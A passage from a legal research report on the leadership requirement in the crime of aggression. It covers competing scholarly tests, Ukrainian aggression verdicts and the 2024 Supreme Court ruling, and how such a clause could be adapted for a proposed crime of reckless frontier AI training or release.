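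Hajdin accepts the phrase "decisive say" but thinks it covers anyone whose contribution to the policy of using force was indispensable, meaning that the state would not have adopted the policy without it. Lawyers call this a "but for" test. It does not require the person to hold office, and Hajdin thinks it also answers Heller's point that industrialists merely help. A pilot who drops the bombs controls the bombing but not the policy, while an industrialist who takes no part in the bombing may have been indispensable to the government's decision to go to war. So a person can be an accomplice to the attack and still control the state's action in the sense that the leadership clause requires.

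He supports this with the drafting history, citing the 2009 report for his claim that the drafters "clearly understood" the words to be broad enough for people outside the formal leadership. The report records something weaker. After noting the general agreement on Article 25(3 bis), it adds that "the view was also expressed" that the provision could cover people "not formally part of the relevant government, such as industrialists". It does not name the delegation that expressed this view or record that anybody agreed. The others may have stayed silent because they accepted the point or because they saw no need to argue about it.

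Even if everyone in the room had agreed, the remark would not prove Hajdin's test. It concerned industrialists with "effective control" over the state's political or military action, and McDougall would also call them leaders. The two sides therefore disagree about fewer people than their language suggests. Both tests cover a tycoon who picks the defence minister and gives the president instructions. They differ on a tycoon whose help the government needs but who cannot tell it what to do.

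### The trouble with "indispensable"

Hajdin takes the word "indispensable" from Judge Hebert, who wrote in the Farben case that the defendants had "carried out activities indispensable to creating and equipping the Nazi war machine". But Hebert was describing the company's contribution to rearmament, not to any decision to attack, and he was not defining a leader.

Hajdin's versions of the test do not consistently separate equipping a war from deciding on one. His 2022 Just Security article refers to an indispensable contribution to the "formulation or execution" of the policy, while his longer essay later that year refers only to formulation. The second version is better, because any sole supplier of fuel or shells may be indispensable to execution. Yet the essay still gives, as an example of controlling the state, a helper without whose supplies the offender would not have committed aggression.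 If providing the means is enough, the test again fails to distinguish suppliers from those who shape policy.

Causation is also a poor guide to power. Suppose Arvenia's parliament has 201 members and must approve the invasion. If the vote is 101 to 100, every member of the majority was indispensable, so on Hajdin's test all 101 had a decisive role. If it is 102 to 99, no single member was indispensable, so none had a decisive role. Whether a backbencher counted as a leader of the state would depend on how one colleague voted.

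The same problem arises with suppliers if the test is whether a person's agreement is indispensable. If only one firm can make the missiles that the plan requires, its director's agreement is indispensable. If two firms can make them, neither director's agreement is indispensable, even though both may be just as eager for the war and just as close to the president. The test would therefore cover too many monopolists and too few other people.

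Some people cause wars without having power over anybody. For example, an exile from Tolm might use forged documents to persuade Arvenia's president that Tolm is defenceless and its people would welcome an invasion. The war would not have happened without the forgery, but nobody would say that the exile was in a position to control Arvenia. Hajdin answers the charge of over-breadth by saying that the prosecution must still prove the criminal conduct and the state of mind, which would leave only a few defendants. This does not help here, because the exile knew exactly what was going on.

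The difficulty is the word "position", which describes standing power a person has before and apart from the event, whereas a "but for" test is applied in hindsight to identify what mattered in one event. A better version of Hajdin's idea might ask whether the government needed the person's agreement and could neither have forced it nor got what it needed from someone else. That would be something like a veto, which is a kind of control. This test would cover the rare industrialist who could have stopped a war and exclude the exile, who could have stopped nothing once the president was convinced. It would still need some way to handle the 101 members of parliament, each of whom held a veto that day.

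McDougall's reading fits the clause's current wording better. Hajdin makes a persuasive case that a leader need not hold office, but not that being necessary to a decision is the same as controlling the state.

### Seven defendants

The table applies the two readings to people who might face charges over Arvenia's invasion, assuming that each knew the facts and knowingly contributed to the war.

| Person | If control means the power of command | If an indispensable contribution to the policy is enough |
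|---|---|---|
| President who ordered the invasion | Leader | Leader |
| Chief of staff who planned it | Probably a leader | Only if the decision depended on him or her |
| Finance minister who found the money | Only with a real say over war | If the government could not have decided on war without the minister |
| Arms maker | Not a leader | If the decision depended on that firm |
| Newspaper editor who campaigned for war | Not a leader | If the campaign made the decision possible |
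| Religious leader who blessed it | Not a leader without political power as well | If the blessing made the decision possible |
| Bomber pilot | Not a leader | Not a leader |

The chief of staff is the one case in which Hajdin's test may be the narrower of the two. If the president has already decided on war and tells the chief of staff to prepare it, the chief of staff's contribution to the policy is not indispensable, because someone else could draw up the plan. But the chief of staff runs the army, and it would be strange to say that such a person does not direct the state's military action. Hajdin might reply that commanding an army satisfies "direct" whether or not it satisfies "control", but his essay treats a decisive role in forming the policy as the minimum for every leader.

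Whether a finance minister meets the "control or direct" test depends on the constitution and on current politics. The job alone is probably not enough, because running the treasury does not give a minister control of foreign or military policy. A minister is much more exposed to liability if they sit in the war cabinet and can block its decisions, or if they lead a small coalition party and could bring down the government by resigning. The Nuremberg record offers little help, because the American judges acquitted Hitler's finance minister based on what he knew, not how much power he had.

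The arms maker's case depends largely on what would have happened if the owner had refused. Farben's directors worked under a government that had threatened to seize firms that did not cooperate. If Arvenia could take over the factory, the owner's consent was never indispensable, and the owner would fall outside even Hajdin's test. The test is most likely to cover a private supplier whose government respects property and has no other supplier.

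Private armies are a harder case than factories. In the Just Security article, Hajdin raises the example of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, whose executives commanded soldiers. Sending mercenaries to attack another state can be an act of aggression by the state that sends them. The head of such a company could argue that he or she was only a contractor, and the prosecutor could answer that the contractor was directing part of the state's military action. This is the strongest argument the text offers for charging a businessman. But directing one force on one front looks more like a field commander's work than a leader's, and the case would probably fail unless the company's head also had a say in the war as a whole.

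Hajdin himself gives the example of a mainstream newspaper editor who wins the public support without which the government could not have resorted to force, but who does not take the decision. He thinks this may amount to decisive influence. This is the least convincing of his cases, because persuading people is influence, and the definition of control he adopts excludes mere influence. His test would also expose journalists to prosecution for successful advocacy, if a court could determine which newspaper had made the difference. The cleric who blesses the war is in the same position as the editor, unless the cleric can also give orders to ministers.

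Nobody in this debate wants to prosecute the pilot who carries out a raid. Hajdin's test also excludes a junior officer who passes on the order because, although the raid might not have happened without that officer, the state would normally have found another way to carry it out.

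## How Ukrainian courts have applied a leadership limit

The ICC has never tried anyone for aggression, but Ukrainian courts have been trying people for it since 2015. They had no leadership clause at first, and some convicted guards and truck repairers. In 2024 the Supreme Court read a leadership limit into the law. The Ukrainian cases are the best available evidence of what such a limit changes, although the Supreme Court's limit is looser than the ICC's.

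### An offence with no named offender

Article 437 of Ukraine's Criminal Code punishes planning, preparing or starting an aggressive war, or conspiring to do so, with seven to twelve years in prison. Waging such a war, or "aggressive military operations", carries ten to fifteen. *Prosecution of the Crime of Aggression in International and Ukrainian Jurisdiction* (Korynevych, Senatorova and Shepitko, 2023) traces the wording to the Nuremberg trials. Like the London Charter, the article does not limit who can commit the crime. Трибунал для Путіна (2024) ("Tribunal for Putin"), a Ukrainian human rights initiative, pointed out in a brief to the Supreme Court that the Allies did not need such a limit because they picked the defendants themselves. Ukrainian prosecutors were applying the same wording to whomever the army captured.

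The first verdict came in September 2015 from a court in Toretsk, in the Donetsk region. JusticeInfo's *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression* identifies one defendant as Vladimir Starkov, a serving Russian soldier who oversaw ammunition for a unit of the "Donetsk People's Republic" (DNR), a force that Russia controlled. The other, Ruslan Lotko, was a Ukrainian who repaired the unit's trucks and carried its weapons. Ukrainian troops had caught them that July with a truckload of ammunition. Both pleaded guilty, so the court did not examine all the evidence. It reasoned that they had waged an aggressive war by moving ammunition that the DNR used in the fighting. It sentenced Starkov to 14 years and Lotko to 10.

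Over the next two years, courts also convicted a checkpoint guard, a tank gunner, a platoon commander, and a captain and a sergeant in Russian military intelligence. In the intelligence case, the Kyiv judges held that fighting as members of a terrorist organisation was itself aggressive military action.

Other judges did not accept this. In May 2017 a court in the Zaporizhzhia region acquitted a man of aggression because the prosecution had not shown that he managed anything. *Persons who may be held liable for the crime of aggression*, an analysis by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, quotes the court's reasoning that waging a war means "managerial actions", such as commanding forces or changing the war plan. The same year, courts cleared a DNR cook, a man who kept watch at military positions and a man who repaired equipment.

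These acquittals are hard to reconcile with the convictions. Lotko, who had repaired trucks, received a ten-year sentence. In June 2017 a court in Sloviansk convicted Serhii Pylypenko, who had guarded warehouses, dug trenches and watched over captured soldiers, as an accomplice in waging the war. His duties were only slightly more military than those of the acquitted lookout.

One of the three judges in Pylypenko's case dissented. She wrote that waging a war meant carrying out military plans or commanding troops, so an offender needed authority and influence over the course of the war. A dissenting judge made the same argument in the case of Andrei Langer, whom the DNR had recruited from a Russian prison with a promise of release. That dissent is less useful as a precedent because the judge also described the fighting in eastern Ukraine as an internal armed conflict, which would mean that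 nobody could have committed aggression there.

Sapozhnikova (2023), in *Планування, підготовка, розв'язування та ведення агресивної війни*, a review for the Ukrainian Helsinki Human Rights Union, found 20 verdicts on the public court register between February 2014 and September 2023. They covered 25 defendants, and four of them were acquittals on the aggression charge. Prison terms ran from fifteen years down to two and a half, because some judges went below the legal minimum for defendants who showed remorse or had small children. Sixteen of the defendants were Ukrainian citizens and only eight were Russian, an odd result for a crime that consists of leading a state into an attack on another. (The register is incomplete, so there may have been more cases.)

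Most of the 20 verdicts do not mention a leadership element. Korynevych and colleagues write that none of them does, but a verdict of May 2023 discusses it at length.

The courts convicted two prominent men in this period, both in their absence. In 2019 a Kyiv court found Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's fugitive former president, guilty as an accomplice. He had signed a letter on 1 March 2014 asking Vladimir Putin to send troops, and the judges held that a request from someone of his status had made the invasion look lawful. Another court convicted Oleg Belaventsov, a retired Russian vice admiral who had pressed Ukrainian naval commanders in Crimea to change sides. Yanukovych's title helped the invasion, but he had already fled Kyiv and did not control any state's army, so it is doubtful that he could be a defendant at the ICC.

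### What it cost to have no limit

Tribunal for Putin's brief set out the practical case for a leadership limit. Its main legal objection to applying Article 437 without one was combatant immunity, the rule that a state may not punish enemy soldiers merely for fighting. If anyone could be guilty under the article, every Russian soldier in Ukraine would be a criminal for taking part. The Farben judges had raised much the same worry. The objection is strong for Russian regulars but weaker for Ukrainian citizens who joined the DNR, because Ukraine treats DNR units as illegal armed groups and can punish membership separately.

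The other objections were about workload and prisoner exchanges. Investigators already had more than 80,000 war crimes cases, and the brief warned that hundreds of thousands of aggression cases could push the justice system to the edge of collapse. Exchanges would also slow down, because the authorities would have to suspend a prosecution or lift a sentence for each Russian they sent home. For example, President Petro Poroshenko had to pardon Starkov in December 2015 before Ukraine could exchange him for a captured intelligence officer.

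Sapozhnikova feared that Russia would retaliate by giving Ukrainian prisoners of war maximum sentences for fighting, and that Ukraine would then have no good legal reply. She also thought that anyone Ukraine convicted on this basis would have a strong complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, because Article 7 of the European Convention forbids punishment without law.

### The ruling of 28 February 2024

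Case 415/2182/20, which settled the question, concerned members of a Russian-controlled militia in the Luhansk region. According to the court's announcement, Ukrainian Judiciary's *The Grand Chamber of the Supreme Court defined the characteristics* (2024), they fired on Ukrainian positions in 2014 on the orders of unidentified Russian officers. They also kidnapped six people at gunpoint and used them for military work. The lower courts convicted them of waging an aggressive war and several other crimes, and lawyers for two of the men appealed.

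The judges who first heard the appeal asked two academic institutions whether Article 437 applied to everyone or only to a special class of offender, and the institutions gave opposite answers. In February 2022 the judges referred the case to the Grand Chamber, the Supreme Court's most authoritative panel, which decided it two years later.

The Grand Chamber quashed both men's aggression convictions because they had carried out orders and had no influence over how Russia conducted the war. The leadership limit did not affect their convictions for war crimes, which covered the kidnappings, or for belonging to an illegal armed group.

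The journal *Право України* published the central paragraphs as *Тлумачення змісту діянь, зазначених у ст. 437 Кримінального кодексу України (злочин агресії)* (2025). Under paragraph 45, people can commit the crime if their official powers or their actual standing in society enable them to do any of the following:

- exercise effective control over political or military actions, or direct them;
- significantly influence "political, military, economic, financial, informational and other processes", at home or abroad;
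- direct particular areas of political or military action.

The first item is close to the ICC's test. The second resembles the American tribunals' "shape or influence" test, but that test concerned influence over a state's *policy*, and "processes" is a much looser word. The third would cover many field commanders whom the High Command judges acquitted because they were below the policy level.

Other paragraphs vary in how strict they are. Paragraph 43 defines waging an aggressive war as playing a "decisive role" in forming or carrying out a state's policy of aggression, which seems nearly as strict as the ICC's clause. Paragraph 44, on aggressive military operations, covers people who organise particular battles and strikes, as a battalion commander does. Paragraph 46 requires either relevant powers and resources or enough standing to influence the decisions of those in authority. People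 who might qualify under paragraph 47 include members of parliament, party leaders, diplomats, commanders of illegal armed groups, and people who hold no post but can affect military and political events.

The judges knew they were departing from international law. They reasoned that a state may decide for itself whom to hold responsible, and cited *Jorgic v. Germany*, a 2007 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Under that judgment, national courts may choose between readings of an international crime as long as their choice fits the essence of the offence. Ukrainian Judiciary's *Judge of the Grand Chamber of the Supreme Court analyses approaches* (2024) reports that Mykola Mazur, a Grand Chamber judge, later said the test was broader than the Rome Statute's.

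Even the ruling's supporters disagree about how far it extends to business people. Truth Hounds, which advised the judges, thinks it covers those who took an active part in deciding on the aggression and could influence the plans. Stanislav Kravchenko, the president of the Supreme Court, went further in May 2026. According to SUD.UA's *Supreme Court* (2026), he said that business people who effectively facilitate aggression can be responsible, including by making weapons or building strategic facilities for the aggressor. Under that standard, the Krupp and Farben directors would have faced a serious risk of conviction. His standard also depends on how much a person helped instead of how much power they had, which goes beyond the published paragraphs of the ruling.

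### Verdicts since the full-scale invasion

Prosecutors had begun to focus on more senior suspects before the Supreme Court required it in 2024, so the ruling does not fully explain the change. Yuriy Belousov, who supervised war-related cases at the Prosecutor General's Office, described an unwritten "general+" rule to the Media Initiative for Human Rights (MIHR), a Ukrainian organisation, for *Convicting Putin* in 2023. Under this rule, his office opened aggression cases against military officers only if they held a general's level of command, and then worked upwards to ministers and politicians. He said ordinary soldiers could be tried only for war crimes.

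Between the invasion of February 2022 and August 2026, Ukrainian courts delivered six verdicts on aggression, all in the defendants' absence. The last column of the table is a judgement about the "control or direct" test, which the ICC has not yet applied.

| Defendant | What he ran | Sentence | Would he meet the ICC's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Vitko | Russia's Black Sea Fleet during the seizure of Crimea in 2014 | 15 years | Possibly |
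| Igor Turcheniuk | National guard forces in three southern regions | 15 years | Possibly |
| Vladimir Spiridonov | Four tactical groups and two other units under Turcheniuk | 15 years | Doubtful |
| Mikhail Kalupin | A national guard brigade and six battalion or tactical groups | 15 years | Doubtful |
| Vitaly Savelyev | Russia's transport ministry | 15 years | Only with a real say over the war |
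| Oleksiy Tereshchenko | One cargo ship | 12 years | No |

The May 2023 verdict on Vitko has a separate section on who can commit aggression. The Kyiv judges noted that Article 437 sets no limit, but thought it sensible to respect the crime's international origin and its "extremely limited range of subjects". They found that Vitko had both planned and commanded the Crimean operation. They applied the ICC's standard voluntarily, nine months before the Grand Chamber adopted a wider one.

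Savelyev commanded no troops, but the court convicted him of aiding the war by providing railcars, building up a reserve of rolling stock and giving military trains priority. Hitler's finance minister successfully argued lack of knowledge at Nuremberg, a defence that nobody running Russia's railways in 2022 could have made.

Nine more cases were pending in August 2026, also in absentia. The defendants include Russian ministers, commanders of large units and the heads of state-owned arms enterprises. The arms cases may produce the first modern rulings on whether industrialists can be guilty of aggression, but those rulings will apply only imperfectly to the heads of private companies, because the head of a state enterprise is already partly an official.

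Ukrainian prosecutors have charged at least 293 officials with involvement in waging the war. MIHR's larger 2023 figure of 671 suspects in the main case includes people suspected of related offences, such as violating Ukraine's territorial integrity. Anna Rassamakhina, a lawyer at MIHR, told JusticeInfo that many of the defendants might not qualify under the Rome Statute. She described the current targets as the "middle ranks", people who make a substantial contribution to the aggression.

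### The captain of the *Sparta IV*

Ukraine's security service, the SSU, says the Russian cargo ship *Sparta IV* carried military equipment from Russia's base at Tartus in Syria to the port of Novorossiysk between 25 February and 7 March 2023. The load included two air-defence systems, eleven trucks and six trailers. A Ukrainian court convicted the captain, Tereshchenko, of aiding the war of aggression. It relied on his authority, since he commanded the crew, supervised the loading, handled the documents and set the route. He had also switched off the transponder that broadcasts the ship's position.

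JusticeInfo rightly calls this verdict questionable because the judges did not ask whether Tereshchenko could significantly influence military operations or direct any area of them. He helped Russia's war, but so had Starkov and Lotko when they drove ammunition out of Donetsk, and his twelve-year sentence falls between theirs. The Supreme Court had meanwhile adopted a leadership limit to prevent such convictions.

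The wording partly explains this. Almost anyone with a responsible job directs something, and a court can call a single shipment an "area" of military action if the test sets no minimum size. The ICC's clause is vague about how much control a person needs, but it does specify that the control must be over the political or military action of a state. A captain does not have that control, even if he has complete authority on board.

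The charge also matters, because the Grand Chamber's test describes who can commit the acts in Article 437. The two men who won in 2024 had been convicted of committing the crime themselves, while Tereshchenko was convicted of helping. In many legal systems, an ordinary person, such as a go-between in a bribery case, can be an accomplice to an offence that only an official can commit. On that view, the judges did not need to find that Tereshchenko was a leader. They seem to have thought that they did, since they explained why his authority was sufficient, but another court could skip that step.

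This is one of six verdicts, and the other five defendants all held senior posts. But both filters should have stopped the case, since a merchant captain is clearly not equivalent to a general, and neither did. The verdict may also take a long time to correct. The 2024 ruling came about because lawyers for convicted men appealed, and a Russian captain who never attended his trial has little reason to fight the verdict in Kyiv.

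### The 2026 draft law

In 2021, Ukraine's parliament passed a bill that would have written into Article 437 a leadership requirement similar to the ICC's, but the president did not sign it. A 2022 bill without this requirement also failed. When Ukraine ratified the Rome Statute in 2024, it amended other parts of its criminal code but not Article 437.

A new draft, *Main Provisions of the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2026), dated 15 July, would replace the article. It adopts the Rome Statute's requirement of a grave violation of the UN Charter and raises the maximum sentence to life. According to its title, it aims to align Ukrainian law with the Rome Statute, but its definition of the offender copies the Grand Chamber's three-part test almost word for word. The explanatory note concedes that this test is broader than the one in international law, but argues that a narrower test would decriminalise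 the acts of "a large group of Russian officials" and that this would be undesirable for national security.

That argument has some force. A minister who only supplies trains commits no war crime, so the aggression charge may be the best one available. But the same argument would justify almost any boundary, because every limit on a crime excludes some people. The note itself warns that an unreasonably broad reading could lead to convictions that defendants could not have foreseen, contrary to Article 7 of the European Convention.

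For the same reasons, the drafters propose no leadership requirement for accomplices, whereas Article 25(3 bis) of the Rome Statute imposes one. Under the draft, Tereshchenko's conviction would be sound without any finding about his influence. Pylypenko was also convicted as an accomplice, for guarding warehouses and prisoners. Under the draft, only combatant immunity or a prosecutor's decision not to charge would protect someone in his position.

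## What a leadership clause would say in an AI risk crime

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an AI crime that only leaders can commit, so the clauses below are illustrations drafted for this report. Most of the aggression clause is easy to adapt, because a company, like a state, usually has a few people who can commit it to a course of action. It is harder to define what those people would be guilty of. The crime of aggression requires a state to have breached the UN Charter, but no treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system anyone may train or release.

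### Proposals that come close

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* defines omnicide as the intentional destruction of humanity. It argues that omnicide differs from both genocide and crimes against humanity and needs its own convention. It argues that the convention is urgent because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could let many governments and private groups cause human extinction on their own. The crime would therefore apply to anyone. A leadership clause would defeat its purpose, since a lone attacker who releases an engineered virus may not lead anyone.

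Omnicide would also not cover most of the conduct that worries people about AI developers. An executive who releases a dangerous model hoping it will be safe does not intend to destroy humanity. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum responded to the proposal by suggesting a "manslaughter-like" version for people who take a high risk of destroying humanity. That would be much closer to an AI risk crime. The reader did not expect anything like it until states had criminalized the first use of nuclear weapons.

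McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, proposed a crime called postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". McKinnon, a political theorist, lists AI among the possible causes, along with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. The crime would be complete once someone created or worsened an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out the species if it continued, even if nobody had died.

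She expects that only companies and states could do this systematically, so a court would need a principle for deciding which individuals are responsible for what the group does. She leaves that principle for later work. A leadership clause could supply it, and her own argument gives some support to this idea. She thinks that ordinary people do no wrong when their daily lives add to global warming, but that some agents have an influence that "marks them off from ordinary people".

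Campaigners for a crime of ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, talk most openly about prosecuting company bosses. Fiji, Samoa and Vanuatu formally proposed the crime to the ICC in September 2024, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Ecocide as the Fifth International Crime* (2025). Mackintosh (2021), in *The ICC Should Recognize Ecocide as an International Crime*, calls it "largely a corporate offense" and thinks managers would have much to lose by being tried in the same court as war criminals. The Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide* expects the law to hold "key decision-makers individually responsible". But the definition an expert panel drafted in 2021 contains no leadership clause. It covers anyone who commits unlawful or wanton acts knowing that severe and either widespread or long-term damage is substantially likely, so a site foreman could be guilty. In effect, its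 supporters are relying on prosecutors to choose senior defendants.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would instead hold developers criminally liable as companies. He considers AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision, which could hire people online to carry out parts of a crime. He proposes that some offences should require no proof of intent or negligence, because thousands of people may contribute to a product and often no single person intends or foresees the harm it does.

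That is a good reason where the harm comes from too little testing or poor data, but a weaker one for the decision to start a very large training run or publish a model, because somebody has to approve the money and the launch. Krook's solution would also not work at the ICC, which cannot try companies.

Coco's *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* applies the existing rules on joint offending, helping and the responsibility of superiors to people who use AI to commit international crimes. This covers a commander who uses AI to commit a war crime, but it does not make building a dangerous system an offence.

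### Adapting the aggression clause step by step

The aggression clause covers people who control or direct "the political or military action of a State". Unchanged, it would cover the head of an AI company only if that person also controlled a government. The obvious change is to replace a state's political or military action with a developer's decisions to train or release frontier models.

The word "decisions" is important because a clause about the company's action in general would cover a finance director who controls the budget but has no say over models, and a clause about directing the training would cover the engineer who supervises a run from day to day. Similarly, authority over one ship was enough to convict the captain of the *Sparta IV* in Ukraine.

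The clause needs to mention training as well as release because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

The clause should also apply to any company or project, whatever its legal form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's AI law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for European purposes. If the clause covered only the leaders of whichever company the law treats as the provider, a prosecutor might have to charge directors in Dublin who had little say over which models OpenAI trains.

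The phrase "in a position effectively to" can stay. It makes the test depend on actual power, which job titles in this industry don't reliably show. A "chief scientist" may choose what the company trains next, or run a research group and advise the people who choose. The negotiators' footnote at Kampala should also stay. It allows several people to hold the position at once, and few companies leave such decisions entirely to one person.

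An AI risk crime should also keep the requirement that the accused personally took part in planning, preparing, initiating or executing the act. A chief executive who resigned before anyone proposed the training run would not be guilty, because they took no part in it. Planning a run that the board then cancelled would not be a crime either.

The limit then has to cover accomplices, as Article 25(3 bis) does for aggression. If it covered only the main offenders, as Calderon-Meza would prefer, a very large number of people could be guilty as accomplices. For example, Article VIII of a 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, forbids states to assist prohibited research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing", supplying controlled tools or chips, or arranging collaborations. These are sensible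 duties for governments, but if the same acts made individuals accomplices, a lecturer and the staff of a data centre would be included.

The aggression rule on knowledge can carry over too. The accused would have to know the facts that made the run or release a serious breach, such as the amount of computation or the results of safety tests.

### The missing wrong

An act of aggression is wrong because it breaks a rule that states had already accepted. They renounced war by treaty in 1928, seventeen years before the Allies charged anyone with starting one. The leadership clause identifies who is responsible for the breach but does not define it, so an AI risk crime that borrowed only this clause would criminalize holding a leadership position without specifying any prohibited conduct.

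An agreed limit on training would be the closest equivalent to the Charter, and the 2025 draft treaty contains one. Its Article IV bans training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computation, and bans using more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. Runs above 10^22 need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The 10^24 limit is low enough to rule out some models that companies were training in 2025.

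McKinnon's account of drunk driving explains how such a limit could support a criminal offence. Legislators look at how often drivers with various blood alcohol levels cause deaths, choose a level, and make it a crime to drive above it. A prosecutor then does not have to show that a particular driver was likely to kill someone. A cap on computation would work the same way. The court would ask how large the run was, and nobody would have to estimate the probability of human extinction.

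But computation is a cruder measure than blood alcohol. The draft's commentary acknowledges that a limit based on what a model can do would be better, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The commentary also assumes that the computation needed to reach a given ability level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in 2028 would produce a model as capable as one trained with 27 times as much computation in 2025.

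The draft deals with this by letting the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately, for thirty days, if delay would be a security risk. After that, its Executive Council has to approve the change. That may be good regulation, but it does not suit criminal law, because under Article 22 of the Rome Statute nobody is guilty unless their conduct was a crime when it took place. The offence would need to use the limit that was published and in force when the run began.

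The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The ICC could not apply that presumption to a defendant, because the Rome Statute forbids reversing the burden of proof. If the offence were the breach itself, the court would not need the presumption.

The draft treaty imposes its duties on governments, each of which undertakes to stop its own companies from exceeding the limits. So the underlying act would be a training run that the treaty requires states to prohibit. The training caps would not cover the release of a model that was already trained when the treaty came into force. An offence of releasing models would need a separate rule, perhaps a ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain capability. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.)

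A second possibility is to make it a crime to break the company's own safety policy. This would avoid waiting for a treaty, but the defendants would have written the rules they were tried under, and could change them. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. It released three more versions by the end of May (Anthropic, 2026), and a fourth took effect in July.

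Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company cannot commit to following on its own. Anthropic still promises to delay development where it has a clear lead over its competitors. If breaking such a promise were a crime, company lawyers would probably advise against making one.

A third possibility is a general standard with no numerical limit, such as McKinnon's recklessness or the ecocide definition's "wanton." The panel used "wanton" to mean reckless disregard of damage clearly excessive in relation to the expected benefits. A court applying this standard would have to weigh a model's benefits against harm that might never occur.

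Krook expects developers to argue that AI is useful enough to justify large risks. He replies that several chief executives have publicly predicted that AI might end the world, which he treats as an admission that the harm would outweigh any benefit. This is more a debating point than evidence, because someone may believe that AI in general could end the world and still honestly think that the model being released next week is harmless.

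The agreed limit is the best of the three. Executives would know in advance what they may not do, and judges could decide whether someone had exceeded the limit. Its drawback is that states would have to agree to the treaty first, and the 2025 draft concedes that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

A clause about control over decisions assumes that somebody controls them. The companies' own policies suggest that this is true, at least on paper.

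Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or release plans that follow from it. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and also approves relevant decisions on models. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors.

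When the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies are already creating, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This gives more people power over the decision when the overall danger is high, so more people could fall under a leadership clause.

The policy would also make it easier to prove what the leaders knew. The Farben prosecution failed partly because knowledge of the company's role was spread among many people. At Anthropic, the two people who decide receive the report and internal criticism of it, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted text. A prosecutor could easily show that the chief executive had read it. The 200 employees would know the same facts, and without a leadership clause their only protection would be that the crime requires taking part in the decision or helping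 with it.

OpenAI separates advice, decision and oversight. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders, which can recommend approving a model, testing it further or adding protections, and which sends its advice to "OpenAI Leadership for final decisions". Leadership may approve or reject these recommendations, so a person would not meet a control test merely by sitting on the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, oversees major releases, according to OpenAI (2025).

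These documents show who signs off on safety. They are weaker evidence of who decides to fund a training run, because a founder or large investor may have more power over that than anyone the policy names. A prosecutor would also need minutes and messages, and could use public acts as evidence. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The announcement does not prove that he decided alone, but someone who can stop releases is in a strong position to control them.

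Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger from AI depends largely on what its builders choose to do, and on what the societies governing it choose. A drafter of an AI risk crime would have to say which of the people who build AI make those choices.

### Three versions of the clause

All three versions could share the same core:

> A person commits the crime by planning, preparing, initiating or executing a training run or release that, by its character, gravity and scale, manifestly breaches the agreed limits. The person must know the facts that make it a breach and must fall within the leadership clause. Anyone who orders, encourages or assists the crime is liable only if they also fall within that clause.

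"Manifestly" would exclude a run that exceeded the limit by one per cent because somebody miscounted, as it probably excludes the Arvenian border patrol. "Developer" means any company, public body or other project, whatever its legal form. The versions differ only in the leadership clause:

- Control or direct: the person is in a position effectively to exercise control over, or to direct, a developer's decisions to train or release frontier models.
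- Indispensable contribution: the person made a contribution to the developer's decision without which the developer would not have taken it.
- Shape or influence: the person has the power to shape or influence a developer's decisions to train or release frontier models, and takes a substantial part in carrying out the decision.

The second version follows Hajdin's test for aggression, and refers to the *decision* rather than the *run* so that it does not cover every sole supplier. The third takes its requirement of a substantial part from the Ministries judges.

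### Nine people under the three clauses

Suppose Corvane, an invented company in Arvenia, trains a model with 10^26 operations, a hundred times the agreed limit, and then publishes the weights in breach of a rule on release. In the same year, the Arvenian government also breaks the training limit in a project of its own. Everyone in the table knew the limit and the size of the run. Everyone except the last person took some part in one of these breaches, and the last person downloaded Corvane's model, removed its safeguards and published the result.

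| Person | Control or direct | Indispensable contribution | Shape or influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive who approved the run | Covered | Covered, unless the company would have gone ahead anyway | Covered |
| Chief scientist who proposed it | Only with a real say over what the company trains | If the company would not have chosen it otherwise | Covered |
| Controlling shareholder who pressed for it | Covered if the board in practice does what the shareholder wants | If the decision depended on the shareholder's money or votes | Covered |
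| Outside director who voted for it | Only if the board really decides | If one vote made the difference | Probably covered |
| Head of safety who signed it off | Only with power to stop the run | If the company would not have gone ahead without the signature | Covered |
| Training team lead | Not covered | Normally not covered | Doubtful |
| Chief of the computing supplier | Not covered without a say in what Corvane trains | If the decision depended on that supplier | Covered if Corvane shapes its plans around the supplier |
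| Minister who funded the state project | Covered if the minister also decides what it trains | If the government would not have approved it without the minister | Covered |
| Person who modified the released weights | Covered for that person's own project, but not for Corvane's | Same | Same |

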